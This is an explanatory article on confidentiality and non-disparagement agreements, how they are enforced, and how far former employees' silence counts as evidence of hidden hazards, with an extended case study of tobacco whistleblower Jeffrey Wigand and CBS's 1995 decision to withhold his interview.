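# Confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements and what insider silence can show

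## What do confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements forbid?

A confidentiality agreement, often called a non-disclosure agreement or NDA, is a contract not to reveal specified information. A non-disparagement agreement is a contract not to criticise a company. Employers ask people to sign them on hiring, on leaving, or when settling a dispute. The contracts matter to outsiders because outsiders draw conclusions from what former staff do not say. They reason that if insiders knew of a grave hazard, some who left would have said so, and since none has, there is probably no such hazard. Well-known examples include the confidentiality agreement that bound Jeffrey Wigand, a former tobacco executive, in the 1990s, and the agreements that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked departing staff to sign, which became public in 2024.

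The argument from insider silence assumes that people who leave a company would report a danger if they knew of one. Suppose twelve engineers resign from a battery maker over two years, and each accepts three months' pay in return for a promise not to criticise the firm. The public hears nothing if the batteries are safe, or if they catch fire in testing and all twelve engineers keep their promise. An outsider who knows only that twelve people left quietly cannot tell which is the case.

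### Information and criticism

A remark can breach a confidentiality agreement without breaching a non-disparagement agreement, and vice versa. If an engineer tells a reporter that a battery cell caught fire in a test last March, the engineer has breached an NDA that covers test results, even if the news doesn't hurt the company. Sharing good news about a secret new material would breach it too. If the engineer says only that the managers are careless and that nobody should buy the product, the remark reveals no confidential fact but breaches a non-disparagement agreement. Repeating criticism that newspapers have already printed could also breach that agreement.

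American federal law makes much the same distinction. The *Speak Out Act* of 2022, which deals with sexual harassment and assault disputes, defines a nondisclosure clause as one in which the parties agree not to discuss conduct, a settlement or information, and a nondisparagement clause as one in which a party agrees not to make a "negative statement". Everyday usage is looser. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), for instance, calls both kinds NDAs. "Gag agreement" is a convenient term for either one when the difference does not matter.

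Telling the truth gives a speaker little protection under a non-disparagement agreement. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, so a defendant can win by proving the statement true. A non-disparagement claim is instead based on the speaker's promise not to disparage, and the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that many courts have found truthful statements disparaging.

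The American federal judge Jerome Simandle applied this reading in *Moreno v. Tringali* (2017), a case between two rival dealers in used cosmetic lasers. They had settled a lawsuit by promising not to disparage each other or cast each other "in a negative light". Rory Tringali later emailed customers about supposed victims of Michael Moreno's company, and said that everything he wrote was true. Simandle held that Moreno did not have to prove that the statements were false or made with malice. The dispute was between competitors, but Simandle relied on ordinary contract principles and on similar rulings elsewhere. In one of these, a California court found that a man had breached his settlement by emailing accusations to a journalist, even though the information was old, and "probably even if it was true".

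Courts outside the United States have reached similar results. The law firm Withers describes an English case in which a defendant promised not to make "derogatory" comments and, by choosing that word, in effect gave up truth as a defence. Such promises can also cover opinion. In a 2023 Australian case, the broadcaster Ten took its former employee Peter van Onselen to court over a newspaper article. The judge rejected his argument that the clause covered only bad-faith statements that went beyond fair comment, as the law firm Clayton Utz recounts in *"You can't say that!" Testing the boundaries of non-disparagement clauses*.

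### What people receive for signing

O'Connor (2021), in *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers*, found NDAs in settlements, severance packages and the standard text of American employment contracts. A new employee signs one in return for the job. Non-disparagement clauses can also be a condition of employment, as they were for many staff at Google DeepMind's AI laboratory in London, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*.

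A departing employee may be offered a separation agreement, a contract in which the employee usually makes promises and waives legal claims in exchange for money or benefits. A lawyer's commentary in Fortune (2024) says non-disparagement clauses have long been standard in these contracts. The employee can usually decline to sign, forgoing the extra money but remaining free to speak.

The choice is harder when the company puts at risk something the employee already has. Vested equity is a share in the company that an employee has already earned, and a clawback is when the company takes back earned pay or equity. At a young company whose shares have risen steeply, vested equity can be worth more than years of salary, which is why OpenAI's terms for departing employees drew so much attention.

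In a legal settlement, a person drops a claim, typically for payment, and both sides may promise to keep quiet. These promises can be less balanced than they look. According to the Fortune commentary, an employee who hears that a former employer is still disparaging them may find it nearly impossible to take meaningful legal action.

A company can later free someone from a gag agreement by issuing a statement called a release.

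### How companies enforce them

A company usually enforces these agreements by suing for breach of contract. It can claim damages and ask for an injunction, a court order that forbids further statements. Tringali's settlement set damages of at least $5,000 for each violation. Simandle counted eleven violations, awarded $55,000, made an earlier injunction permanent, and ordered Tringali to pay Moreno's legal costs. Several of the violations were emails to a single customer, so a person can breach such a clause without speaking to the press. Tringali had not answered the complaint, so the court treated many of the alleged facts as admitted.

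Some companies can also use a forfeiture clause, which lets an employer cancel a former employee's benefits if that person does certain things. In the HR Policy Association's *Non-Competes Survey Results 2023*, a January 2023 survey of employers, about half of respondents listed disparaging the company as a trigger, and about four in five listed breach of a confidentiality agreement. A company that holds the benefits can cancel them without suing, so the former employee has to go to court to get them back.

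Whoever publishes the information can also be threatened with a claim of tortious interference, the civil wrong of inducing someone to break a contract with a third party. The television network CBS held back its interview with Wigand in 1995 partly because it feared such a claim.

Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi (2021), in *Bundling Postemployment Restrictive Covenants*, observe that a firm suing under an NDA must show that the worker misused its information, and that a secret violation may be hard to prove. An anonymous tip is therefore safer than an interview. But the Upjohn Institute reports that job seekers find less anonymous sources more credible, and the same is probably true of people judging a warning about a hazard. So gag agreements most restrict public testimony from named people, which would be the most persuasive kind.

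### Why a doubtful clause still deters

Courts will not enforce every clause in these agreements. A British lawyer told O'Connor that companies do not intend to enforce the broadest ones. But a former employee cannot be sure that a clause won't be enforced without paying for legal advice, and perhaps for a trial. A DeepMind employee quoted by Wilkins thought the company's clause served to "basically intimidate people" even if no court would uphold it.

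The best evidence on this point comes from noncompetes, a related kind of contract that bars a worker from joining a rival firm. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) used data on 11,500 people in the American labour force. It found that workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often and tended to avoid competitors when they did move, even in states that do not enforce noncompetes. Mistaken beliefs about enforceability explain part of this pattern. *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (Prescott and Starr, 2024) found that employees tend to think even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are binding, and that this belief probably leads them to pass up better jobs.

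Those results come from surveys, and workers who sign noncompetes may differ from others in ways that surveys don't measure. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr (2026), in *Clause and Effect*, avoided that problem by randomly varying the terms of about 14,000 offers of short-term work at two finance firms. Removing the noncompete raised movement between the competing firms by 36 to 52 per cent.

None of this measures speech directly. A clause that may be unenforceable would probably deter speech more than job changes, since a better job can make up for the legal risk and a public warning usually pays nothing. Evidence on speech itself also suggests that NDAs deter it. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr found in *Nondisclosure agreements and externalities from silence* that workers in three states put more negative information into online reviews of their employers after those states stopped employers from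 using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct.

### Ordinary reasons, and how common the contracts are

Most of these contracts serve ordinary purposes unrelated to hidden dangers. *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants* (2015) points out that a key employee who leaves can seriously harm a firm by taking its confidential business information to a competitor. NDAs also protect customers' private data. In a settlement, each side may want to end the dispute without further public attacks, and the person who complained may value privacy as much as the company does. The Upjohn Institute's summary, though critical of broad gag agreements, calls protecting trade secrets a legitimate purpose of narrow NDAs.

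The most detailed figures come from two surveys that Balasubramanian and colleagues ran in 2017 with the pay-data company Payscale. Of 33,637 workers, weighted to resemble the American workforce, about 57 per cent said they were definitely or probably bound by an NDA, and another 8.5 per cent did not know. Of 1,855 firms, 71 per cent used NDAs with all their employees and another 17 per cent with some. These firms were larger than the average American business, so the share across the economy is probably lower than the combined 88 per cent.

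Other estimates for workers are lower. Above the Law's *Stats of the Week* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 people in which about 45 per cent said they were subject to an NDA. *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements* (Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) gives a range of 33 to 57 per cent for American workers and a figure of 73 per cent for those in computer and mathematical jobs, the group closest to AI company staff.

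Non-disparagement agreements are harder to count. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention but did not measure them, and most employment contracts are private. For British civil settlements there is only a rough guess. The *NDA Data and Statistics Fact Sheet UK*, which is critical of NDAs, cites some lawyers' estimate that more than 90 per cent include an NDA. Some NDAs also forbid signers to mention the NDA itself, as Arnow-Richman and colleagues note, so outsiders often cannot find out which former employees are free to talk.

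NDAs are so common, even among safe companies, that a company's use of them is very weak evidence that it is hiding a hazard.

### Silence as evidence

A prior is the probability a reader gives a claim before considering new evidence. A likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here the claim is that a hidden hazard exists, and the evidence is that former staff have said nothing. If they were free to speak and would almost certainly have done so, silence would be much less probable with a hazard than without one. The ratio would be far below one, and the reader should worry less. A gag agreement makes silence more probable if the hazard is real, which pushes the ratio up towards one. At a ratio of one, silence is not evidence either way, and the prior stays the same.

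How much insider silence can show depends on how many people would speak despite an agreement. Thomas Le Bonniec, who worked for an Apple subcontractor, listened to recordings from the voice assistant Siri that he believed violated users' privacy. Fortune (2023) reports that he went public because he decided that exposing the practice mattered more than the risk of breaking his agreement. More people would probably speak if the hazard were graver.

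Whether people adjust for gag agreements in practice is uncertain. Two recent economics papers on job seekers start from different assumptions. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* assumes that job seekers heavily discount the absence of bad news about an employer when NDAs are common. *Building Human Capital* allows that they may take what they see at face value, without considering what NDAs have suppressed.

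A protected disclosure is a report that the law shields from retaliation or contract claims, usually because of what it concerns and who receives it. In the United States, for example, a company cannot enforce NDA language that stops someone from taking information about a violation of federal law to the government, according to The Signals Network's guide for whistleblowers, *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials* (2021). A former employee who says nothing in public may therefore still tell a regulator a good deal. Le Bonniec, who went public about Siri, also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, in 2020 that the subcontractor's nondisclosure form impeded reports of wrongdoing to the agency. Fortune was the first to report on that complaint, in 2023.

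So "no insider has spoken" often means only that no insider has spoken publicly. It would be more reassuring if insiders had told regulators nothing either, but gag agreements seem to reduce reports to regulators too. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, by Cheng, Li and Yang, compared workplaces in states that had restricted NDAs with workplaces elsewhere. Where the restrictions took effect, whistleblowers prompted significantly more federal safety inspections, and the number of reported violations rose.

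## What did Jeffrey Wigand's agreement stop him from saying?

Jeffrey Wigand made no public accusation against his former employer for more than two and a half years after it fired him. For much of that time he was secretly advising a federal regulator about the company.

Wigand is a biochemist who had spent most of his career in health-care companies. In January 1989 he became head of research and development at Brown & Williamson (B&W), the third-largest American tobacco company and a subsidiary of the British group BAT Industries. The job paid about $300,000 a year. He had a staff of 243 and a budget of more than $30 million, according to Brenner (1996) in *The Man Who Knew Too Much*.

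### The contract

B&W fired Wigand on 24 March 1993. His employment contract already contained a secrecy clause. He negotiated his own separation terms because he could find no lawyer in Kentucky willing to oppose the company, according to *Testimony of Dr. Jeffrey Wigand Before the House Subcommittee on Workforce Protections* (2007). He got two years of salary and health insurance. He badly needed the insurance because one of his young daughters had spina bifida, a birth defect of the spine, and her care was expensive.

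In September 1993 B&W sued Wigand for breaking the secrecy clause. He says he had told another employee his annual salary, while Frontline's *Jeffrey Wigand* reports that he had told a colleague details of his separation agreement. On either account he had revealed nothing about tobacco. B&W stopped his severance pay and health insurance when it filed the suit, and offered to restore both if he signed a stricter, lifelong agreement. He signed, and he says he received nothing in return beyond the benefits the company had already promised him.

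The wording is public because Wigand's lawyers later filed the agreement in a Kentucky court. *Promises of Silence* (Garfield, 1998) quotes its central passage. The agreement treated "any and all information" that Wigand had acquired through his job as confidential, whether or not it was a trade secret. He promised not to disclose any of it, and not to make any statement that could disparage the company, its employees or its products, or "otherwise reflect negatively on B&W".

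The document was therefore both a confidentiality agreement and a non-disparagement agreement. The confidentiality part covered laboratory results, meeting minutes and executives' remarks. Wigand would arguably have breached the non-disparagement part by telling a newspaper that B&W's cigarettes cause cancer, even though public health officials had been saying this about cigarettes for decades.

Wigand says the agreement also kept him from discussing the company's internal workings unless a B&W lawyer was present or had approved his words beforehand. He understood that he also had to tell B&W when congressional investigators contacted him. A term like that keeps a former employee quiet and lets the company find out who is asking questions.

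### What Wigand knew

B&W had hired Wigand to help develop a cigarette that would cause less disease. In September 1989 he met the research heads of BAT's other tobacco companies in Vancouver. He says they discussed how to make a safer product and took it for granted that nicotine was addictive. According to Wigand, a company lawyer named Kendrick Wells, who had not been there, then cut the minutes from 12 pages to two and a half and removed the substance of the discussion. Brenner reports that Wells disputed this under oath, testifying that the chief executive at the time had assigned Wigand to revise the minutes.

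Wigand said he complained to Thomas Sandefur, then B&W's president, and that Sandefur told him to stop talking about a safer cigarette. In the interview that CBS eventually broadcast, 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996), Wigand explained that the worry was legal, because selling one cigarette as safer implies that the company's others are unsafe, and smokers who sue can use that against it.

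His second accusation concerned coumarin, a sweet flavouring. B&W had taken it out of cigarettes but still used it in Sir Walter Raleigh pipe tobacco, and the law did not require the company to disclose that tobacco's ingredients. In 1992 Wigand read a draft report from the National Toxicology Program, a federal testing programme, that classified coumarin as a carcinogen. He says that he asked Sandefur to remove it at once, and that Sandefur refused because sales would suffer and told him to keep looking for a substitute. Wigand says he put his objection in a memo. He later told the Baltimore Post-Examiner, in *Tobacco whistleblower Jeffrey Wigand goes on the record about ‘The Insider’*, that nobody has ever found the memo.

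The third accusation was about Sandefur's testimony to Congress in April 1994, after Wigand had left. Sandefur, by then chief executive, testified along with the heads of six other tobacco companies and said under oath, "I believe that nicotine is not addictive." Wigand called this perjury, because people at B&W routinely described their business as delivering nicotine. He added that the company used ammonia compounds to help the lungs absorb nicotine faster.

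Company documents support Wigand's account of what B&W knew and sold. A paralegal named Merrell Williams had taken thousands of pages of B&W's confidential papers from a Louisville law firm. Stanton Glantz, a professor of medicine who analysed them, told 60 Minutes that B&W and its parent had known 30 years earlier that nicotine was addictive and that smoking caused cancer. Company documents also showed coumarin in the pipe tobacco until at least 1992. But the main evidence for what Sandefur said to Wigand in private is Wigand's own word.

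Wigand did not see the most damaging research while he worked at B&W. When he asked whether the company had studied nicotine's effects on the body, colleagues told him it did not do that kind of work. Brenner reports that Wigand learned of the health research BAT had done in Switzerland in the 1970s only when he read the papers Williams had taken. A company can therefore keep such research even from its head of research, and some former staff may be silent because they never saw it.

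### The company's answer

Lawyers for B&W and Sandefur told 60 Minutes that Wigand's accounts of his conversations with Sandefur were "absolutely false". Gordon Smith, a B&W lawyer, said the company had fired Wigand for being "less than truthful" and abusive to co-workers, and predicted that cross-examination would expose him as "a master of deceit" (Los Angeles Times, *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*).

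B&W also hired private investigators, and its lawyers compiled a 500-page dossier that accused Wigand of offences ranging from wife-beating to a false dry-cleaning claim for $95.20. A public relations consultant, John Scanlon, took the accusations to reporters. The Wall Street Journal checked the dossier and found "scanty or contradictory evidence" for many of the serious allegations. It found others plainly untrue, including a claim that Wigand had pleaded guilty to shoplifting. Smith stood by the dossier.

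The dossier left out B&W's personnel records, which showed good appraisals for Wigand's first three years and worse ones in the fourth. That pattern fits both the company's account of a difficult manager and Wigand's account of a scientist who had begun to object.

Wigand's grievance and his earlier testimony were better reasons to doubt him than the dossier. Reason's *Tobacco Row* (1996) called him a disgruntled former employee, and he did have a grievance, since B&W had fired him, sued him and cut off his daughter's insurance. More seriously, he had already given sworn testimony that helped the company. In April 1994 a Justice Department lawyer questioned him about fire-safe cigarettes, which are less likely to start fires. Brenner reports that he said nobody could develop a safe cigarette and that, as far as he knew, B&W had never committed fraud.

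The first answer is compatible with his later claims, because a safer cigarette can still be unsafe. The second is hard to reconcile with them. Wigand said he had stuck to the company line on the advice of B&W's legal department, and a B&W lawyer sat in on his testimony, as the agreement required. If his explanation is right, the company's hold over him led him to give false reassurance as well as to stay silent. Anyone who read that testimony in 1994 would have had what looked like a good reason to trust B&W.

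The company's position was also awkward because it accused Wigand of lying about B&W while suing him for passing on information he had acquired there. In June 1996 the New York Appellate Division refused B&W's request for CBS's unbroadcast material for that suit in *Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Wigand* (1996), partly because the broadcast interview already gave B&W "ample proof" that Wigand had broken his agreements. The judges also quoted B&W's view that he was "totally lacking in credibility". A company has little reason to sue over confidential information unless some of it is genuine, though both complaints can be true if Wigand revealed some real secrets and invented other things.

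### Private disclosure, 1994 and 1995

In early 1994 members of Congress and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were investigating the tobacco industry. The FDA, which regulates medicines, was considering whether it could regulate tobacco too. Congressional staff asked Wigand for help. He told them he would need a subpoena to testify, but he helped them understand tobacco science. He also told B&W about the contacts. That April anonymous callers threatened to harm his daughters. Wigand suspected a link with his report to B&W but has said he cannot prove one. He stopped telling the company about his contacts with investigators.

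In May 1994 Wigand began helping the FDA. He travelled to its offices in Maryland under assumed names, used unmarked entrances, and had the code name "Research". He insisted on dealing directly with the commissioner, David Kessler, and a small group of staff. He taught them cigarette design and tobacco chemistry, told them about Y-1, a tobacco genetically engineered to contain more nicotine, and guided them through documents the agency had obtained.

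Wigand's help probably made the FDA's inquiries more precise. Brenner explains that tobacco companies often answered subpoenas with tons of paper, but that the FDA, perhaps with Wigand's help, could ask B&W for particular documents. Frontline credits him with helping the agency get thousands of pages of evidence by the end of the summer of 1994.

The timeline below draws on Wigand's testimony, 60 Minutes and Brenner. For November 1995, it draws on Shepard's *Fighting Back* (1996) and The Roanoke Times' *Tobacco Informant Questioned* (1995).

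| Date | Who heard from Wigand | What they heard |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 1994 | Lowell Bergman, a CBS producer | An analysis of leaked papers from Philip Morris, a rival company; nothing about B&W |
| Spring 1994 | Congressional staff | Explanations of tobacco science |
| April 1994 | A Justice Department lawyer | Testimony favourable to B&W |
| From May 1994 | The FDA | Cigarette design, nicotine chemistry and the meaning of company documents |
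| Early 1995 | Lawyers for the television network ABC | Technical advice on a libel suit by Philip Morris |
| August 1995 | CBS, on camera | The accusations against B&W and Sandefur |
| 17 November 1995 | Readers of the New York Daily News | The same accusations, from a leaked CBS transcript |
| 29 November 1995 | Mississippi and Justice Department lawyers | Testimony in private |
| 26 January 1996 | Readers of the Wall Street Journal | Extracts from the Mississippi testimony |
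| 4 February 1996 | CBS viewers | The interview itself |

The passage Garfield quotes makes no exception for regulators, so on its face Wigand's work for the FDA breached it. But B&W did not know about the meetings, so it could not sue over them.

### The deposition and the lawsuit

CBS had decided that autumn not to broadcast the interview, but the Daily News report made the accusations public. B&W sued Wigand four days later, on 21 November 1995, for fraud, theft and breach of contract. A Kentucky judge temporarily barred him from disclosing information designated as trade secrets.

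Meanwhile Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, was suing 13 tobacco companies to make them pay for smoking-related illness. He had subpoenaed Wigand to give a deposition, which is sworn testimony taken before a trial, but under the Kentucky order Wigand could be held in contempt of court if he revealed what he knew. The Mississippi Supreme Court let the deposition go ahead despite B&W's request to stop it.

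Wigand testified in Pascagoula, Mississippi, at the end of November. B&W immediately asked a court to hold him in contempt. According to *Kentucky court gags tobacco researcher, Mississippi court orders him to testify* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1995), the Kentucky Supreme Court suspended the order against him in early December and agreed to hear his appeal. Wigand did not go to jail. Brenner describes him as being under a Kentucky restraining order, again or still, in late January 1996.

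PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls the deposition the most important single piece of evidence to come from inside the industry. The public could not read it at first because Judge William Myers had sealed the testimony, and Moore would not describe it to reporters, as The Seattle Times reported in *Tobacco Insider Interviewed* (1995). Two months later, The Wall Street Journal published extracts from a leaked copy. The first two public reports of Wigand's accusations therefore came from leaks, first of the CBS transcript and then of the deposition.

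The lawsuit continued for another year and a half. B&W's lawyers questioned Wigand for 11 days. In April 1996 his lawyers asked the Kentucky court to declare his agreements with B&W unenforceable, arguing that they violated public policy. It is uncertain whether they would have won, because American courts had rarely considered the question. Garfield cites a review that found no reported case in which a court had refused to enforce a confidentiality agreement because the employer had no legitimate interest in hiding information of public concern.

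B&W's suit against Wigand never reached a final judgment, because the company dropped it as part of a much larger settlement. On 20 June 1997 the tobacco companies agreed to a proposed $368 billion settlement with the attorneys general of about 40 states. Wigand says the attorneys general threatened to abandon the deal unless B&W ended its case against him, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Jeffrey Wigand* also describes the dismissal as a condition of the deal. Congress never passed the legislation that the settlement needed, and the states and companies negotiated a different settlement in 1998. Wigand nevertheless says he has been free to speak since June 1997.

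By then he was teaching high school science for about $30,000 a year, and his marriage had broken down. Armed guards had lived with the family after further threats in late 1995, and in January 1996 someone left a bullet in his mailbox.

### What his silence suggested in early 1995

Someone who followed the tobacco industry in February 1995 could have concluded that B&W probably wasn't hiding anything serious, because its former head of research would probably have known about it and said so. He had left almost two years earlier, on bad terms, and had not accused the company of anything.

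Wigand did have serious accusations, and he was already helping the FDA investigate. The observer would have had trouble discovering either fact, or even that the lifelong agreement existed. Brenner writes that Wigand did not tell Bergman about the agreement at first, although Bergman knew that the severance terms kept Wigand from discussing B&W. Bergman's colleague got a copy only in 1995, about a year after Bergman and Wigand met.

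An observer who knew about the agreement could still have given Wigand's silence too much weight, because Wigand had other reasons to keep quiet. He had also said nothing publicly during his four years at B&W, and he told Congress that he had a family, a mortgage, a large salary and a daughter who needed medical insurance. He told Brenner that if B&W had "just left me alone, I probably would have gone away" and found another job. By that account, the lawsuit that produced the stricter agreement also helped turn him against the company.

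The timing of Wigand's decision to talk suggests that his severance money kept him quiet at least as much as the agreement did. The agreement was lifelong, so it still applied when CBS interviewed him in August 1995. But his severance package had ended in March, and he had told Bergman that he could not talk about B&W before then. Wigand gives more weight to the internal tobacco documents he read that year, which convinced him that the industry had deceived the public. He read them within a few months of his severance ending, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

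The observer had better evidence in the long articles that the New York Times ran in June 1994, based on the B&W papers that Williams took. Those papers showed what the company had known about nicotine and disease, and Wigand's silence was no reason to doubt them.

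## Why did CBS withhold the Wigand interview in 1995?

On 3 August 1995 Wigand accused B&W in an on-camera interview with Mike Wallace of the CBS programme 60 Minutes. CBS did not air the interview for six months because its lawyers had warned that B&W might sue the network over Wigand's confidentiality agreement, even though CBS had never signed it.

### How B&W could have sued CBS

A contract normally creates duties only for the people who sign it, but a claim of tortious interference can reach an outsider who induces a breach. Chasteen (1998), in *In Search of a Smoking Gun*, sets out the elements of the claim and applies them to CBS. B&W would have had to show that:

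- Wigand had a contract with B&W that was in force;
- CBS knew about the contract and knew that the interview would break it;
- CBS induced Wigand to break it, which can mean simply persuading him;
- CBS intended the breach, or was practically certain that it would follow;
- CBS acted improperly; and
- B&W lost money as a result.

Lawyers usually trace the modern claim of tortious interference to *Lumley v. Gye*, an English case from 1853. A theatre operator had persuaded a singer to break her contract with another theatre and sing at his. He lost, even though nobody accused him of force or fraud. Most claims still involve commercial rivals, and the damages can be enormous. A Texas jury awarded the oil company Pennzoil $10.53 billion against its competitor Texaco.

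B&W could probably have proved most of the items on the list. CBS knew about the agreement, and Wallace wanted exactly the information it covered. CBS might have escaped liability if Wigand had come to the programme and offered his story, because a defendant may accept such an offer. Goodale (1995), in *'60 Minutes' v. CBS and Vice Versa*, suggested that Wigand was eager to talk and might have broken the agreement without help from CBS. But the programme's producer, Lowell Bergman, recalled in Frontline's *A Talk with Lowell Bergman* that he had tried for a year and a half to convince Wigand to tell his story in public.

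CBS could not have relied on weaknesses in the agreement either. According to Chasteen, the contract has to be in force, but it need not be enforceable against the person who breaks it. So Wigand might have had a good defence against B&W while CBS still risked liability.

The outcome would therefore have depended on whether CBS acted improperly. Courts decide this by weighing the defendant's conduct and motive and the interests of both sides and the public. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, says that inducing a breach may be justified if the contract helps a company "maintain a condition that shocks the public conscience". Chasteen thought a court could apply those words to an agreement that hid information about public health.

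### Why truth was not a complete defence

American libel law protects news organisations well. Truth is a defence, and a prominent company must show that the journalists knew a story was false or published it recklessly. Don Hewitt, the executive producer of 60 Minutes, said in October 1995 that he didn't think anybody could sue CBS for libel over the Wigand story.

B&W's claim for tortious interference would have been about a broken promise, because CBS obtained information that Wigand had promised to keep secret. A true secret is also worth more to a company than an invented one. Bergman says someone at CBS explained to him that there would have been no interference if Wigand had made everything up, and he concluded that "the truer the story the greater the damages."

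Truth would still have helped CBS indirectly, because a court weighing the public interest would have given more weight to accurate information about cigarettes than to false accusations. But CBS could not be sure beforehand how a judge or jury would decide.

There was also little precedent for the claim. Henry Kaufman, general counsel of the Libel Defense Resource Center, told Shepard that it had never succeeded when plaintiffs made it after publication. Goodale, a former general counsel of The New York Times, found no reported case in which anyone had brought the claim by itself against a news organisation for publishing something. Plaintiffs had added it to libel suits, and judges had almost always dismissed it. B&W had done this in an earlier suit against CBS, and Judge Richard Posner treated the claim as an "end run" around the limits on libel. But B&W won $3 million for libel in that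 case, so CBS knew that the company would sue and could win.

Withholding the broadcast did not remove the legal risk. Chasteen points out that Wigand broke his agreement by giving the interview, so CBS had arguably interfered with the agreement already. Broadcasting the interview would mainly have increased the damages. Goodale also distinguished the interview from the broadcast, and thought B&W would have little interest in suing over the interview alone.

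### From the interview to the broadcast

According to Frontline's chronology, *Anatomy of a Decision*, CBS lawyers first intervened on 6 September. They called Bergman to the network's headquarters, reviewed his notes and methods, and passed on an order from Ellen Kaden, the general counsel, to stop reporting. Six days later Kaden met Bergman, Wallace, Hewitt and Eric Ober, the president of CBS News. She then asked an outside lawyer, P. Cameron DeVore, for a second opinion. On 2 October she announced that he generally agreed with her and that the interview would not run.

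Shepard dates Kaden's intervention to early November, but the chronology's date is more likely to be right, because it matches Bergman's account and Wallace recalled six to eight weeks of argument before the final decision.

Bergman phoned Ober the next day to ask for CBS's position. By Bergman's account, Ober replied, "The corporation would not risk its assets on this story." The Independent later reported that B&W had successfully threatened to sue CBS, but Bergman says that, as far as he and his colleagues knew, CBS withheld the interview without hearing from B&W about the story.

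On 18 October The Wall Street Journal reported on the tobacco industry's use of ammonia compounds. Wigand had guided the reporters, but the article did not name him. According to Frontline, it covered much of the same material as the interview CBS was holding.

The dispute became public on 9 November, when The New York Times reported that CBS lawyers had ordered 60 Minutes not to run the interview. Hewitt said he was "very comfortable" with the decision, and Wallace also said he had no objection to it.

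On 12 November, 60 Minutes broadcast an altered report, which did not name Wigand, on how the tobacco industry intimidates whistleblowers and journalists. Wallace told viewers at the end that CBS management had given in to "perceived threats of legal action". The next evening, he said on the talk show Charlie Rose that "we were simply dead wrong".

On 16 November, The Wall Street Journal revealed that CBS had paid Wigand as a consultant on an earlier story, had promised to protect him financially if B&W sued him for libel, and had agreed not to broadcast the interview without his approval. Wallace had left these facts out. Morley Safer, another 60 Minutes correspondent, had assured the Charlie Rose audience that CBS had not paid its source to talk, and he was furious that nobody had told him.

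On 17 November the Daily News leak made Wigand's name and accusations public. Ober still called the network's decision correct, but he now promised Wigand "full indemnification", meaning CBS would cover his legal costs and liabilities. When B&W sued Wigand, CBS paid for his defence while still withholding the interview.

The Journal published Wigand's leaked testimony on 26 January 1996, and 60 Minutes broadcast the interview on 4 February. Introducing it, Wallace said a lawsuit was still possible. But much of what Wigand said was already in print, so B&W would have had difficulty blaming the broadcast for the harm.

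That testimony was the Mississippi deposition, although two Reporters Committee news items, *Court quashes "60 Minutes" subpoenas in tobacco case* (1996) and *Quashing of '60 Minutes' tobacco subpoenas upheld* (1996), call it grand jury testimony. Wallace called it a "confidential deposition" in the February broadcast, and the Los Angeles Times described it in much the same way the day after the leak. The newspaper separately mentioned a Washington grand jury that was investigating whether tobacco executives had lied to Congress. In a court motion that May, Mississippi's attorney general also complained of leaks from a sealed deposition, according to PR News' *Mississippi Attorney General Seeks Deposition from New York PR*. The confusion may have arisen from the Justice Department's questioning of Wigand in Pascagoula, which The Roanoke Times reported at the time.

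### Was the legal fear reasonable?

CBS's dealings with Wigand gave its lawyers more to worry about than usual. In 1994 the network had paid him $12,000 plus expenses to interpret the leaked Philip Morris papers. Wigand told the Baltimore Post-Examiner that his contract for that work ruled out any questions about B&W. Bergman had also given him a handwritten note promising not to air the interview without Wigand's permission. Bergman later described the note as a courtesy and denied that it gave Wigand a veto.

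Several lawyers told Shepard that CBS would be vulnerable only if it had given Wigand something of value to break his contract. Martin London, who had represented B&W in its libel case against CBS, said after the Journal's report that the network had "given him lots of things".

Goodale found this argument weak. The fee was for a different story, so he thought it a slight disadvantage at worst. The promise about libel applied only if Wigand told the truth, and Goodale doubted it would count against CBS at all. He called a hypothetical case with these facts a "slam dunk win" for 60 Minutes.

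In Frontline's interview *Victor Kovner*, the New York media lawyer said that Wigand's lawyer had asked CBS to cover Wigand's liability for breaking his confidentiality agreement, as well as for libel. Kovner thought that agreeing to cover the breach might well have been tortious interference. CBS could have argued that the First Amendment allowed it to publish urgent health information, but he did not know whether that defence would succeed.

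This problem is likely to recur with any source who has signed a gag agreement. A source in greater legal danger will want more protection from the publisher, and more protection will look more like an inducement to break the contract.

Kovner's reasoning supports CBS's refusal of the wider promise but not its order to stop work, which he called "an extreme overreaction". He said journalists are free to ask for information even when they know the source has promised to keep it secret, and that no court had upheld an interference claim where the breach was incidental to newsgathering.

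Kovner also thought CBS had misstated its reasons. He believed the interview could not run in November because CBS had promised to wait for Wigand's approval, and that the network should have told viewers so. That promise may well have prevented a broadcast on 12 November, but it does not explain why Kaden stopped the reporting in September or why Ober spoke of risking the corporation's assets. Goodale, in Frontline's *James Goodale*, doubted that any such promise had lasted long.

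The story was also unfinished. Bergman told Shepard that he had planned to spend "at least another month, maybe two more" looking for witnesses and documents to support Wigand's claims. So CBS had no completed report to suppress in September, and a responsible editor could have delayed the broadcast until the end of the year. But CBS told Bergman to stop, when doubts about the evidence would have been a reason to keep checking it.

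The best argument for caution was the size of the possible loss. In a speech on 17 October, Hewitt called the threat "a $15 billion gun pointed at your head". He may have been exaggerating, but the Pennzoil verdict showed that juries could award sums on that scale. A 1 per cent chance of losing $15 billion is an expected loss of $150 million, far more than a single news report was likely to earn CBS. A company that considered only its own finances, and not the benefit to smokers of learning what Wigand knew, could therefore have dropped the story even if it expected to win in court.

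### The merger, ABC and the owners' tobacco business

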